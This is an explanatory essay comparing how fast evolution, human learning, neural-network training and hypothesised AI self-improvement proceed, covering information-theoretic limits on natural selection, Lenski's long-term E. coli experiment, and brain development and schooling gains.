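# How fast evolution, human learning, neural network training and AI self-improvement proceed, and what comparing them shows

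## What the four processes are and what it means to compare their speed

Evolution by natural selection, human learning, the training of artificial neural networks and the self-improvement of AI systems are four processes that produce, or might produce, more capable organisms or machines through repeated change. Evolution took about four billion years to produce human brains. A newborn takes about twenty years to become an educated adult. Training a large neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, takes weeks or months. Some writers have argued that an AI able to redesign itself could become far more capable within hours.

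People who forecast AI sometimes compare these durations to infer how fast AI will progress. Whether this inference is valid depends on what "fast" means for each process and how strong the evidence for each process is. Scientists have observed evolution, human learning and network training, while AI self-improvement is a hypothesis with partial evidence.

### The four processes

Evolution changes genomes, the inherited DNA of the members of a population. Copying errors and the reshuffling of genes make individuals differ. Individuals with some genetic variants leave more offspring, so those variants become more common. One cycle is a generation, which lasts less than an hour in the fastest-growing bacteria and two to three decades in humans. Biologists can observe selection in living populations and reconstruct its long history from fossils and comparisons of genomes.

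In human learning, experience changes the brain by strengthening, weakening, forming or removing connections between nerve cells. Corrections come from many sources, as when a dropped cup breaks, a teacher marks a sum wrong, or a child notices that her own guess failed. Learning has no agreed unit equivalent to a generation in evolution.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. The network makes predictions, such as the next word of a text, and a formula measures the error. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. Later stages of training often use a reward instead, which is a score for a good answer or a completed task. One cycle is one update of the parameters, which typically takes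 seconds in large runs.

AI self-improvement would change the design of an AI system. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, lists the parts that could change: the network's architecture, the training methods, the data, and the "scaffolding", meaning the software around a model. Tests would show which changes were worth keeping, and each cycle would end with a finished successor. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the idea to the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and calls the modern version of the idea speculative.

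That modern version is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research organisation, including AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of research work is not by itself evidence of such a loop.

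The word "self-improvement" also covers much smaller things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds researchers using it for a model that revises its own answer, a model trained on data it generated, agents that edit their own code, and systems that conduct AI research on their own. Which meaning is used greatly affects the speed, since a model can revise an answer in seconds while a new frontier model takes months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from one of the leading AI companies, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet".

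| Process | What changes | What selects or corrects the changes | One cycle | The whole | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genomes in a population | Differences in survival and reproduction | A generation: under an hour to decades | About four billion years to human brains | Observed |
| Human learning | A brain | Consequences, teachers, one's own checking | No agreed unit | About twenty years to an educated adult | Observed |
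| Network training | Parameters | Prediction error or reward | A parameter update, typically seconds | Weeks or months | Observed |
| AI self-improvement | The design of an AI system | Tests of each new version | A finished successor, duration unknown | Unknown | Hypothesis with partial evidence |

### Outer and inner processes

The rows of the table are connected. Evolution shaped the human brain, which then learns within a lifetime. Researchers write and revise a program, which a training run then carries out. In each pair, a slow outer process shapes a learner, and the learner then learns through a faster inner process. Machine-learning researchers use the terms "outer loop" and "inner loop" in much the same sense. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) also describes an influence of the inner process on the outer one, called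 the Baldwin effect. Individuals first acquire a useful trait by learning, selection then favours those born closer to having it, and over many generations the trait becomes partly inborn.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared developing a learning machine to evolution. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, educating it, and trying another if it learned badly. The structure of the child machine corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a random mutation.

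A more recent essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares evolution to engineers, the genome to a code repository, learning within a lifetime to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained system's behaviour. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares training to evolution, and human learning to what a trained network picks up from the text it is given, but in both analogies a slow process produces a fast learner.

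The time a learner took can be counted with or without the outer process that produced it. An educated adult took twenty years of learning, or four billion years of evolution plus those twenty. A large network took some months of training, or several decades of research plus those months. Comparing the whole span of evolution with a single training run therefore compares an outer process with an inner one. AI self-improvement is an outer process, because AI systems would take over the work human researchers now do, and a successor with new parameters would still need its own training run.

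### What a rate of improvement is

If a quantity goes from Q₁ at time t₁ to Q₂ at time t₂, its average rate of improvement is the change divided by the time it took, or (Q₂ − Q₁)/(t₂ − t₁). For quantities that grow by multiplication, a factor per year is more convenient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses such factors for algorithmic efficiency, which concerns how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. On one widely used measure, algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so after a year the same result takes about a third of the computation. The time a growing quantity takes to double, in years, is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. For a factor of three, this doubling time is 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

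None of this arithmetic can start until somebody has chosen Q, and the four processes improve different things.

Evolution improves reproductive fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, and only under current circumstances. Intelligence increases where it happens to raise fitness. Fitness is also hard to add up over long periods. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) defines relative fitness by comparing each type with the rest of its population. The average is therefore always one, even after a lineage has adapted for a billion years.

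A growing person gains skills, such as speech, arithmetic or a trade. A training run lowers prediction error or raises reward. Self-improvement, if it happens, would raise research ability, the capacity to make the next AI better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, which applies the research process to itself, from ordinary AI research tools, which make their products more efficient but leave the research process unchanged. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it, also requires growth in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its score on some task.

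Four billion years is sixteen billion times as long as three months. This ratio compares durations, and it would equal the ratio of the two processes' rates only if both had produced the same amount of the same thing.

There is a real kinship between some of these processes, and Frank gives it a mathematical form. He writes one step of natural selection, or of gradient descent, as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

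Here θ is the average traits of a population or the parameters of a network, and Δθ is how much they change in one step. The force f is the slope of performance, meaning how much fitness or accuracy would rise with a small change in each trait or parameter. The matrix M rescales the change that f produces. In a population, M describes how much the traits vary and vary together, so without heritable variation even strong selection changes nothing. The term b collects other systematic shifts, such as the momentum that many training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank states that the equation is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It also doesn't specify how long a step takes. A step can last a second or a generation, so two processes can have the same form and still differ in speed by any factor.

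### Five ways to measure speed

Suppose a painter paints the twelve rooms of a house in twelve days. A crew of six finishes an identical house in one day, because earlier decorators had already painted nine of the rooms. The crew took a twelfth of the time, but it painted three rooms that day to the lone painter's one, so it was three times as fast, not twelve. Each member of the crew painted half a room, which is half the lone painter's pace. A training run resembles the crew's day because it usually starts from text that people spent generations writing and spreads the work over many chips at once.

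The simplest measure is wall-clock time, the time that passes on a clock or calendar, however much work is done in parallel. It is the measure that matters to anyone who has to react to a change, but it is a poor guide to effort. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a human in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and noted that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, the program would take a million working days to write. A quicker method seemed desirable to him, since about sixty people working in parallel would still need fifty years.

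Another way to compare speed is to count cycles. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts twenty years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for each cycle of human evolution. The rate of two updates a second is assumed, not measured. Even with an accurate count, cycles differ in how much they change, since one update to a neural network shifts its parameters slightly, while a finished successor to an AI system may incorporate a year of research.

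A third measure is computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Brains and genomes do not perform floating-point operations, so a FLOP figure for either estimates how much computation a computer would need to do the equivalent. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives an example from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who multiplied an assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain by the roughly 10⁹ seconds in thirty years and got 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine ten times as fast would reach the same total in three years.

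Information gained is a separate measure, counted in bits. One bit is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities. MIT's *Information Theory* page traces the word, short for "binary digit", to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions yield twenty bits, enough to single out one item among about a million. Turing applied the same reasoning to teaching. He argued that if rewards and punishments are the only channel between teacher and pupil, the information that gets through cannot exceed their number, and he concluded that a machine would need a richer channel, such as language. If the feedback carries little information, a learner can therefore do a great deal of computation and gain few bits.

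Most people who ask about speed have in mind capability gained, meaning what the organism or system can do afterwards that it could not do before. Capability is also the hardest of the five to measure. A student and a neural network can sit the same exam, but no exam could also test a lineage of bacteria. We can't infer capability from the amount of computation either. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady gains in capability might require exponentially growing computation, or whether capability might grow in proportion to computation. If computation rises tenfold every year, capability would increase by the same amount each year in the first case and tenfold each year in the second.

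## Natural selection over about four billion years

Life has been evolving for about four billion years, though the true figure could be several hundred million years higher or lower. Fossils give a minimum age for life, because organisms must have existed before the oldest ones preserved in rock. Molecular clocks estimate age from the DNA differences between living species, using fossils of known age to set the rate at which those differences build up. These estimates reach further back than fossils do, but with wider margins of error.

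### A dated chronology

The oldest evidence of life that most geologists accept is a set of layered mounds in Western Australia, which microbes built about 3.5 billion years ago. Geologists have proposed older traces in Greenland rocks about 3.7 billion years old and in a speck of carbon inside a 4.1-billion-year-old crystal, but non-biological chemistry could have produced both. The last universal common ancestor, the population from which every living thing descends, left no identifiable fossil. Some recent molecular-clock estimates date it to about 4.2 billion years ago, only about 350 million years after the Earth formed.

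| Event | Approximate date | Main uncertainty | Time since then, as a share of four billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence of life | 3.5 billion years ago | Disputed traces go back to 4.1 billion | 88% |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion years ago | Other estimates come out several hundred million years later | About all of it |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus | 1.6 to 2.2 billion years ago | The oldest clear fossils give only the later date | 40 to 55% |
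| First neurons | 550 to 700 million years ago | Neurons hardly ever fossilise, and may have evolved more than once | 14 to 18% |
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 6 to 7 million years ago | Estimates run from 5 to 10 million | 0.2% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Depends on which skulls count as members of the species | Under 0.01% |

Life existed for more than four fifths of its history without nerve cells. The age of brains is partly inferred from indirect evidence. In a postscript to his 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) argues that trilobites, sea animals he dates to 540 million years ago, had developed brains, because the thousands of receptors in their eyes would have been useless otherwise. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since then.

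The human part of evolution looks just as short when counted in generations. Asimov Press' *Metaphors for Biology* scales each generation to one second. On that scale, anatomically modern humans appeared about three hours ago, our ancestors separated from the other great apes three and a half days ago, and the dinosaurs died out about a hundred days ago. Worden's 100 million generations would take a little over three years.

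Natural selection favours traits that raise reproductive fitness, so it favours a brain only when the benefits outweigh the energy it uses. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Bacteria have thrived without neurons for the whole period, and sea squirts break down most of the simple brain they had as swimming larvae once they settle on a rock. Because selection was not aiming for intelligence, the four billion years it took are weak evidence about how long a search for intelligence has to take. Observer selection weakens this evidence further, because only a planet where brains evolved can have anyone to study the question.

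### How a population changes in one generation

Four things change the genetic make-up of a population, and they are easiest to follow through the career of a single new variant.

A new genetic variant begins as a mutation, a copying error in the DNA that a parent passes on. In mammals the error rate is roughly one in a hundred million per base (letter of DNA) per generation. A child inherits about six billion bases from its two parents, so it carries about sixty new errors. Most have no effect, and most of the rest are harmful.

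Suppose a variant helps its carriers leave 2 percent more offspring on average than everyone else. Selection is this difference repeated over generations. In Worden's example, one individual in sixteen already has the variant and its share grows by a factor of 1.02 per generation, so about 130 generations pass before half the population has it.

A new variant starts with one carrier, which may die by accident before it reproduces. Drift is change in a population caused by this kind of luck. A variant with no effect, starting as one copy among N, has a 1/N chance of eventually displacing every alternative. In the standard models, even a new variant that increases offspring by 1 percent disappears about 98 percent of the time. Useful mutations therefore often vanish and have to arise again, which accounts for a large part of the waiting time in evolution.

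Recombination reshuffles two parents' genes in their children, so a child can inherit a different helpful variant from each parent. Without it, helpful variants that arise in different individuals compete, because no descendant can inherit both. One lineage has to outcompete the other and then acquire the other's variant through a new mutation.

The natural cycle of evolution is the generation, because selection acts through the number of offspring that different genomes leave, and that number is complete only when a generation has reproduced. An animal that learns to avoid a poisonous berry doesn't pass the lesson on in its DNA. The 130 generations in Worden's example would take laboratory bacteria about three weeks and humans more than 3,000 years.

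How much a population changes in a cycle depends on how much its members differ. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2022), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, start from a known bound on this change. Measured in units of the trait's own spread, the average of any inherited trait, such as beak length, can't change faster than the spread of fitness in the population.

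### From sixteen offspring to a limit in bits

Biologists have also tried to express the limit as information. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the simplest example. Two parents have sixteen offspring, of which two survive to breed, so the population neither grows nor shrinks. Selection has picked one in eight, and

log₂(16/2) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

This is a maximum because it assumes that every death depended on the genes. If a flood first drowns eight of the sixteen at random, selection can act only on the remaining eight, and narrowing those to two gives 2 bits. All the variants under selection in the gene pool must also share the three bits. The limit grows with the logarithm of family size, so a fish that lays a million eggs reaches only about 19 bits. Yudkowsky puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation.

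The idea goes back to 1957, when the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a population to replace one variant with another. In a simplified version for an asexual population, the new variant starts at a share p₀ of the population, and carriers of the old one run a small extra risk s of dying before they breed. When the new variant has reached a share p, deaths from carrying the old one amount to s(1 − p) of the population in each generation, while p grows by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p deaths, in multiples of the population size, for each unit of growth in p. Adding this up from p₀ to 1 gives total deaths of ln(1/p₀) times the population size. For a variant that starts as one in a million, the total is about 14 times the population.

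The total number of deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another does not depend on the strength of selection, s, because a weaker disadvantage kills fewer individuals in each generation but does so for proportionally more generations. For a typical case in species that carry two copies of each gene, Haldane estimated this total at about 30 times the population size. If a tenth of each generation's deaths could contribute to one replacement, it would take about 300 generations.

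In 1961 Motoo Kimura, another founder of mathematical population genetics, calculated how much information a population gains from the deaths that selection requires. When a variant spreads from a share of p₀ to the whole population, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 20 bits for a variant that starts at one in a million. The number of deaths required is also proportional to the logarithm of 1/p₀, so the information gained is proportional to the deaths. By this reasoning, a population that doubles by breeding and halves by dying gains at most 1 bit per generation.

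In a 1995 paper, Worden sought a version of the limit that would also hold for sexual species. He counted only information that shows in the organism's body or behaviour. By this measure, a species with only blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Narrowing a species' spread of body weights from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5 also adds one bit. His limit for such information is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N here is the average number of offspring per couple. The limit applies to the long-run average, so a species can briefly exceed it by switching an old organ back on, as might happen if moles that had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them returned to the light.

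Worden uses the limit to estimate the most information that natural selection could have put into the design of brains. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, 100 million generations would yield 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The human brain's rapid growth took up less than 1 percent of that time, so he concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new compared with other primates.

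### Why sex may raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half goes on to breed.

At the start the positions are random, so the average individual has G/2 good ones, and individuals typically differ from this average by about √G/2. Removing the lower half of this bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 of that spread, or 0.4√G. Any population can make this gain once, but later gains depend on how it reproduces. If offspring are copies of their parents with a few mutations, little variation remains to select from, and the gain falls to about 1 bit per generation. If each child instead mixes the genomes of two parents, most of the spread returns and the next round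 of selection gains almost as much as the first. For a genome with 10⁸ bits, √G is 10,000, so the gain could be thousands of bits per generation, whereas the older limits allow one.

Worden rejects this in his postscript on two grounds. He argues that MacKay's count of good positions doesn't measure anything that shows in the organism. He also objects to adding up fitness position by position. A cell needs every enzyme in the chain of reactions that extracts energy, so fitness behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. As an example, he gives a new organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 percent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits. At 130 generations per step, that takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time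 it takes for useful mutations to appear.

The example assumes that each step can happen only after the one before it. Sex doesn't help much when that is true, as it may be for the parts of an eye. MacKay modelled helpful variants that work independently, which can spread at the same time in a sexual population. Multiplying their fitness effects instead of adding them doesn't by itself change this, because a product of many factors close to one behaves much like a sum. So the disagreement is about how much of evolution consists of many small independent changes and how much consists of parts that have to fit together. Traits such as human height clearly evolve through small independent changes, since thousands of variants with tiny effects influence them.

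Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that explains why the earlier answers differed so much. They measure the information selection has put into a population by how far the outcomes of many runs with selection differ from those of many runs without it. If selection determines exactly which of the four bases is at each of n sites, that is 2n bits. The same definition works for the state of the population, for a genotype drawn from it and for a visible trait, and the amount of information never increases from each of these to the next. A limit on the information in the population therefore also applies to visible traits, which partly answers Worden's first complaint.

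The gain in one generation is at most

ΔD ≤ k N C

where D is the information and N is now the number of individuals in the population. The factor k is 1 without sex, and 2 when each child has two parents that selection has picked. C measures how unequal reproduction is. It is the average of log₂ w over the parents of the next generation, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. In the family of sixteen, the lucky eighth have a w of 8 and everyone else has 0, so C comes to 3 bits, the same number as before. The older limits stop there. The new one multiplies it by the size of the population, and for 10,000 individuals with two parents each, 3 bits become 60,000.

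The multiplication is valid because a generation involves many draws of a parent, and selection can bias each one. Whether these biases add up depends on how strongly selection acts on each variant. If only carriers of one variant can breed, every draw yields that variant, and 10,000 draws give no more information than one. Hledík and colleagues find that such selection gains as little as one bit per unit of C, which is the source of Kimura's and Worden's limits. If selection acts weakly on each of many variants, it can gain up to N bits per unit. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals carried 1,000 variable sites. Selection barely affected any single site but maintained about 0.09 bits at each, for a total of 88 bits.

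The proof of the bound covers the standard models of population genetics, in which the next generation depends only on the present one. C stays small in practice because parents in a stable population can't have unlimited offspring. Some selection always goes to preserving what earlier selection achieved, which uses up C without adding anything. Hledík and colleagues calculate that 600 million bits, the capacity of a tenth of the human genome, could in principle accumulate in a million generations with a population of 10,000 and a C of just 0.03. At one bit per generation, this would take 600 million generations. They add that accumulation this fast probably never happened, since some selection is strong and some of it reverses when conditions change.

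Other objections concern the inputs. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an undated essay, points out that selection among sperm can change a gene pool without any organism dying or failing to breed. Nobody has measured how many bits a wild species gains per generation, so the theory leaves a range of several orders of magnitude, from what strong selection on single variants can deliver to what weak selection on many might. Worden's figure of a megabyte for the brain rests on the low end of that range, so it would be unwise to treat it as a firm ceiling.

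### The 25-megabyte ceiling and its correction

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also estimated how much information selection can preserve. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and in a stable population selection must remove them as fast as they arise. A mutation that kills its first carrier causes one death, and one that kills one carrier in 10,000 also causes one death, after spreading to about 10,000 individuals. Yudkowsky inferred from this old principle, "one mutation, one death", that every base that matters needs the same amount of selection to protect it. With 1 bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million bases, a mammal could keep about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base. The full human genome has 3 billion bases and could hold 750 megabytes.

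He wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it failed to reproduce the result, as he reported in an addendum to the essay. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the number of bases a population could preserve rose with the inverse square of the error rate. For mammals, that would be 10¹⁶ bases, far more than any genome contains.

A summary of the debate on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the essay, explains the mistake. A death caused by one mutation can also remove many others. If individuals carry an average of M harmful mutations, the number varies between them by about √M, so eliminating the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √M at once. This result assumes random mating and perfectly efficient selection, so 10¹⁶ is no more realistic than 25 megabytes, but it is enough to show that the derivation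 fails.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a separate objection, that the number of bits selection chooses is different from the number of bases that do something useful. A few choices, interacting with a lot of random material, can produce a genome in which nearly every base has some function. Yudkowsky partly agreed, since an organism gains many working bases with little selection when a gene duplicates and the copy takes on a new function. But he replied that each of these bases would still need protection from copying errors. That reply relies on the step that the simulation had undermined.

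Hledík and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. With recombination and weak selection, a population can preserve about N/μ bits for each unit of C, where μ is the error rate. With 10,000 individuals and one error in 100 million, this is 10¹² bits, so something other than the error rate must limit real genomes. For organisms that never recombine, the older, stricter limits remain roughly right. The human genome may still contain no more than 25 megabytes of meaningful information, since less than 15 percent of it is under selection that biologists can detect, and many of those bases could change without consequence. In the addendum, Yudkowsky advised people to stop citing his calculation.

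### Evolution at seven generations a day

Biologists can watch natural selection directly in bacteria. On 24 February 1988, Richard Lenski filled twelve flasks with a glucose solution and added nearly identical *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, to each. Every day since, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask. The routine went on through weekends and holidays, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, then stop growing until the next transfer. A hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100 doublings, so each population goes through about 6.6 generations a day.

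Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can revive at any time. The frozen samples let them compare descendants with their ancestors, and allowed the experiment to resume where it had stopped after the pandemic halted it for six months in 2020. The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations. In *Return of the coli*, Barrick (2025) reported in late November 2025 that the laboratory had just frozen its samples for generation 82,500. If the transfers have continued at the usual pace, the populations passed 84,000 generations by the autumn of 2026. These counts are slightly too high for two of the twelve populations, because past contamination had left one 2,500 generations behind and another 500 behind (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*).

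At 25 years per human generation, 82,000 generations correspond to about two million years. The bacteria needed 37.

To measure fitness, the researchers thaw the ancestor, mix it in equal parts with an evolved population and see which grows faster over a day. *Самый длительный эксперимент в своем роде*, a Russian-language news report in Focus, relays Lenski's account of the early results in one population. Fitness rose by about 30 percent in the first 2,000 generations, which took less than a year, in three steps of about 10 percent each. Steps are expected in a population that reproduces without sex, because the carriers of one beneficial mutation take over the flask before the next mutation spreads.

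After that the gains slowed. *What is adaptation by natural selection* describes how researchers compared two simple curves, one that levels off at a maximum and one that never does. The endless one, a power law, fitted better. It has the form

w(t) = (1 + bt)ᵃ

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When researchers fitted the curve to only the earlier part of the record, it still predicted the later part accurately. Growth of this kind has no ceiling, but it gets steadily harder. If a is 0.1, for example, ten times as many generations multiply fitness by only about 1.26. Two causes together are enough to produce such a curve in a model. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete and hold each other back, and the same mutation helps an already fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Twenty years earlier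 a biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, yet every population was still adapting after 61,500.

These gains are relative to competitors. *The stagnation paradox* reports that when the evolved bacteria and their ancestor grow alone in separate flasks, the evolved populations yield fewer cells, although the cells are larger. This corrects the common claim that the evolved bacteria simply grow better. A population can win every competition against its ancestors for decades without becoming more productive by a measure independent of competition.

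Evolution has also changed its own speed. By 50,000 generations, six of the twelve populations had become "hypermutators", with damaged DNA repair and a much higher mutation rate. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* explains that this makes them more likely to accumulate useful mutations, so they can evolve faster, but it also produces more harmful ones.

Once a mutation starts to spread, it can take over a population quickly. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who managed Barrick's laboratory, noticed a colour change in one of the populations, caused by a mutation that has no effect on fitness in the flasks. At 80,000 generations about one colony in a hundred had the new colour, at 80,500 about half did, and at 80,767 all of them did. The change took less than four months. The colour mutation must have spread because it shared a genome with a beneficial one.

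The most famous event took far longer. The flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after about 31,000 generations and 15 years, bacteria in one flask began to eat it. The first citrate eaters used it poorly, but their advantage was still large enough to cloud the flask visibly. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have identified the mutations that started the ability and those that later refined it. It was still unclear why the ability took so long to evolve, and why none of the other eleven populations had evolved it after 30 years with citrate available.

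## A person growing up and being educated over about twenty years

The DNA of a girl born today carries nearly everything she inherits biologically from four billion years of evolution. By twenty, after years of education, she can recognise thousands of objects, speak at least one language, read, and do algebra, and she may be training as a nurse. Her genome contains the instructions for a brain that can learn algebra and nursing, but not the knowledge itself.

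### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

An adult brain consists of nerve cells, or neurons, joined by connections called synapses. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much information it would take to list all these connections. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. To specify where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, and that takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The whole list would need

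10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. Even if every base were devoted to the brain, that would be about 600,000 times too little to list the brain's connections. A list that also gave the strength of each connection would need even more space.

This problem doesn't arise for small nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the same method gives a list of about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Its genome has room for thousands of such lists, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing the wiring instead of a list of connections. A rule can be very short compared with what it builds. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. Real brains seem to repeat more complicated modules, and neuroscientists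 have long speculated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

Zador also argues that these rules make a great deal of behaviour innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. The genome often supplies a structure that experience then fills in. Human infants, for instance, can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which faces belong to their family.

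The size of the genome doesn't settle how much behaviour is innate, because rules for building a general-purpose learner could be as short as rules for building a set of instincts. Zador bases his case for innateness on other animals, and he notes that humans are an outlier, since they spend more time learning than perhaps any other species. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later modelling paper, treats the small genome as the only link between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Its results suggest that compressing a circuit into a small genome favours simple, reusable patterns that can adapt when the environment changes.

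### The first years

The girl has most of her neurons at birth, but far fewer synapses than she will have a year later. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses under an electron microscope in brain tissue from people who had died at different ages. In the part of the cortex that handles vision, synapse density peaks within the first year, well above the adult level, and then falls as the brain removes connections, a process called pruning. In the frontal cortex, which is important for planning, the peak comes a few years later and the decline lasts into adolescence. Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported in 2011 that pruning there continues into the twenties. These counts come from a few dozen brains, each from a different person and examined at only one age.

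Whether a connection in the brain survives depends partly on use. If surgeons remove a baby's dense cataracts too late, her sight remains poor even though her eyes now work, because her visual cortex developed without clear images. Some learning therefore has to happen within a certain period of growth, which limits how far teaching more intensively could shorten the twenty years.

Hearing develops on a similar schedule. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that babies from English-speaking homes could tell apart two Hindi consonants at six to eight months, but that most could no longer do so by the end of their first year. They had adapted to the sounds of English before most of them said their first word.

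People label almost none of this for the child. Zador mentions a network trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs to answer questions about images. A small child would have to ask a question every second or two while awake to get that many answers in a year. He concludes that children can't be learning to sort objects into categories mainly from labelled examples.

### What a year of school adds

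In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2008), Carolyn Hill, Howard Bloom and co-authors measured pupils' yearly progress using the national norms of standard American tests, seven for reading and six for mathematics. They divided the difference between the average scores of successive grades by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A pupil who starts with an average score and gains one standard deviation in a year usually scores higher than about 84 percent of her class did a year earlier.

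| School year | Approximate ages | Gain in reading | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 6 to 7 | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 9 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 11 to 12 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 14 to 15 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 17 to 18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

More than half of the gain between kindergarten and grade 12 comes in the first three years. In an OECD study, Francesco Avvisati and Pauline Givord (2021) found a similar rate for older pupils in other countries, where 15-year-olds gained about a fifth of a standard deviation on the PISA tests over a school year.

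These figures understate how much a 17-year-old learns in a year. The gap between strong and weak pupils tends to widen with age, and dividing a gain by a larger spread in scores makes the same progress look smaller. The tests also measure general reading and mathematics, while an older pupil spends much of her time on chemistry, a foreign language or a trade. The figures do show that the skill gained in a year varies with age, even on a single kind of test.

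Not all of the gain is due to school, because children also mature and learn at home. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) tried to separate these effects by combining data from studies of more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies compared people before and after a government raised the school-leaving age, and others compared children whose birthdays fell just either side of the cutoff for starting school. An extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the method, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points).

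### Learning what others discovered

At seven the girl takes a few weeks to learn that the 3 in 35 stands for thirty. Mathematicians in India developed this way of writing numbers, including a zero, over several centuries, and merchants in Europe took several more to give up Roman numerals for their accounts. At seventeen she learns the basics of calculus in a term or two. Newton and Leibniz worked them out in the 1660s and 1670s, some nineteen centuries after Archimedes calculated areas and volumes by related methods.

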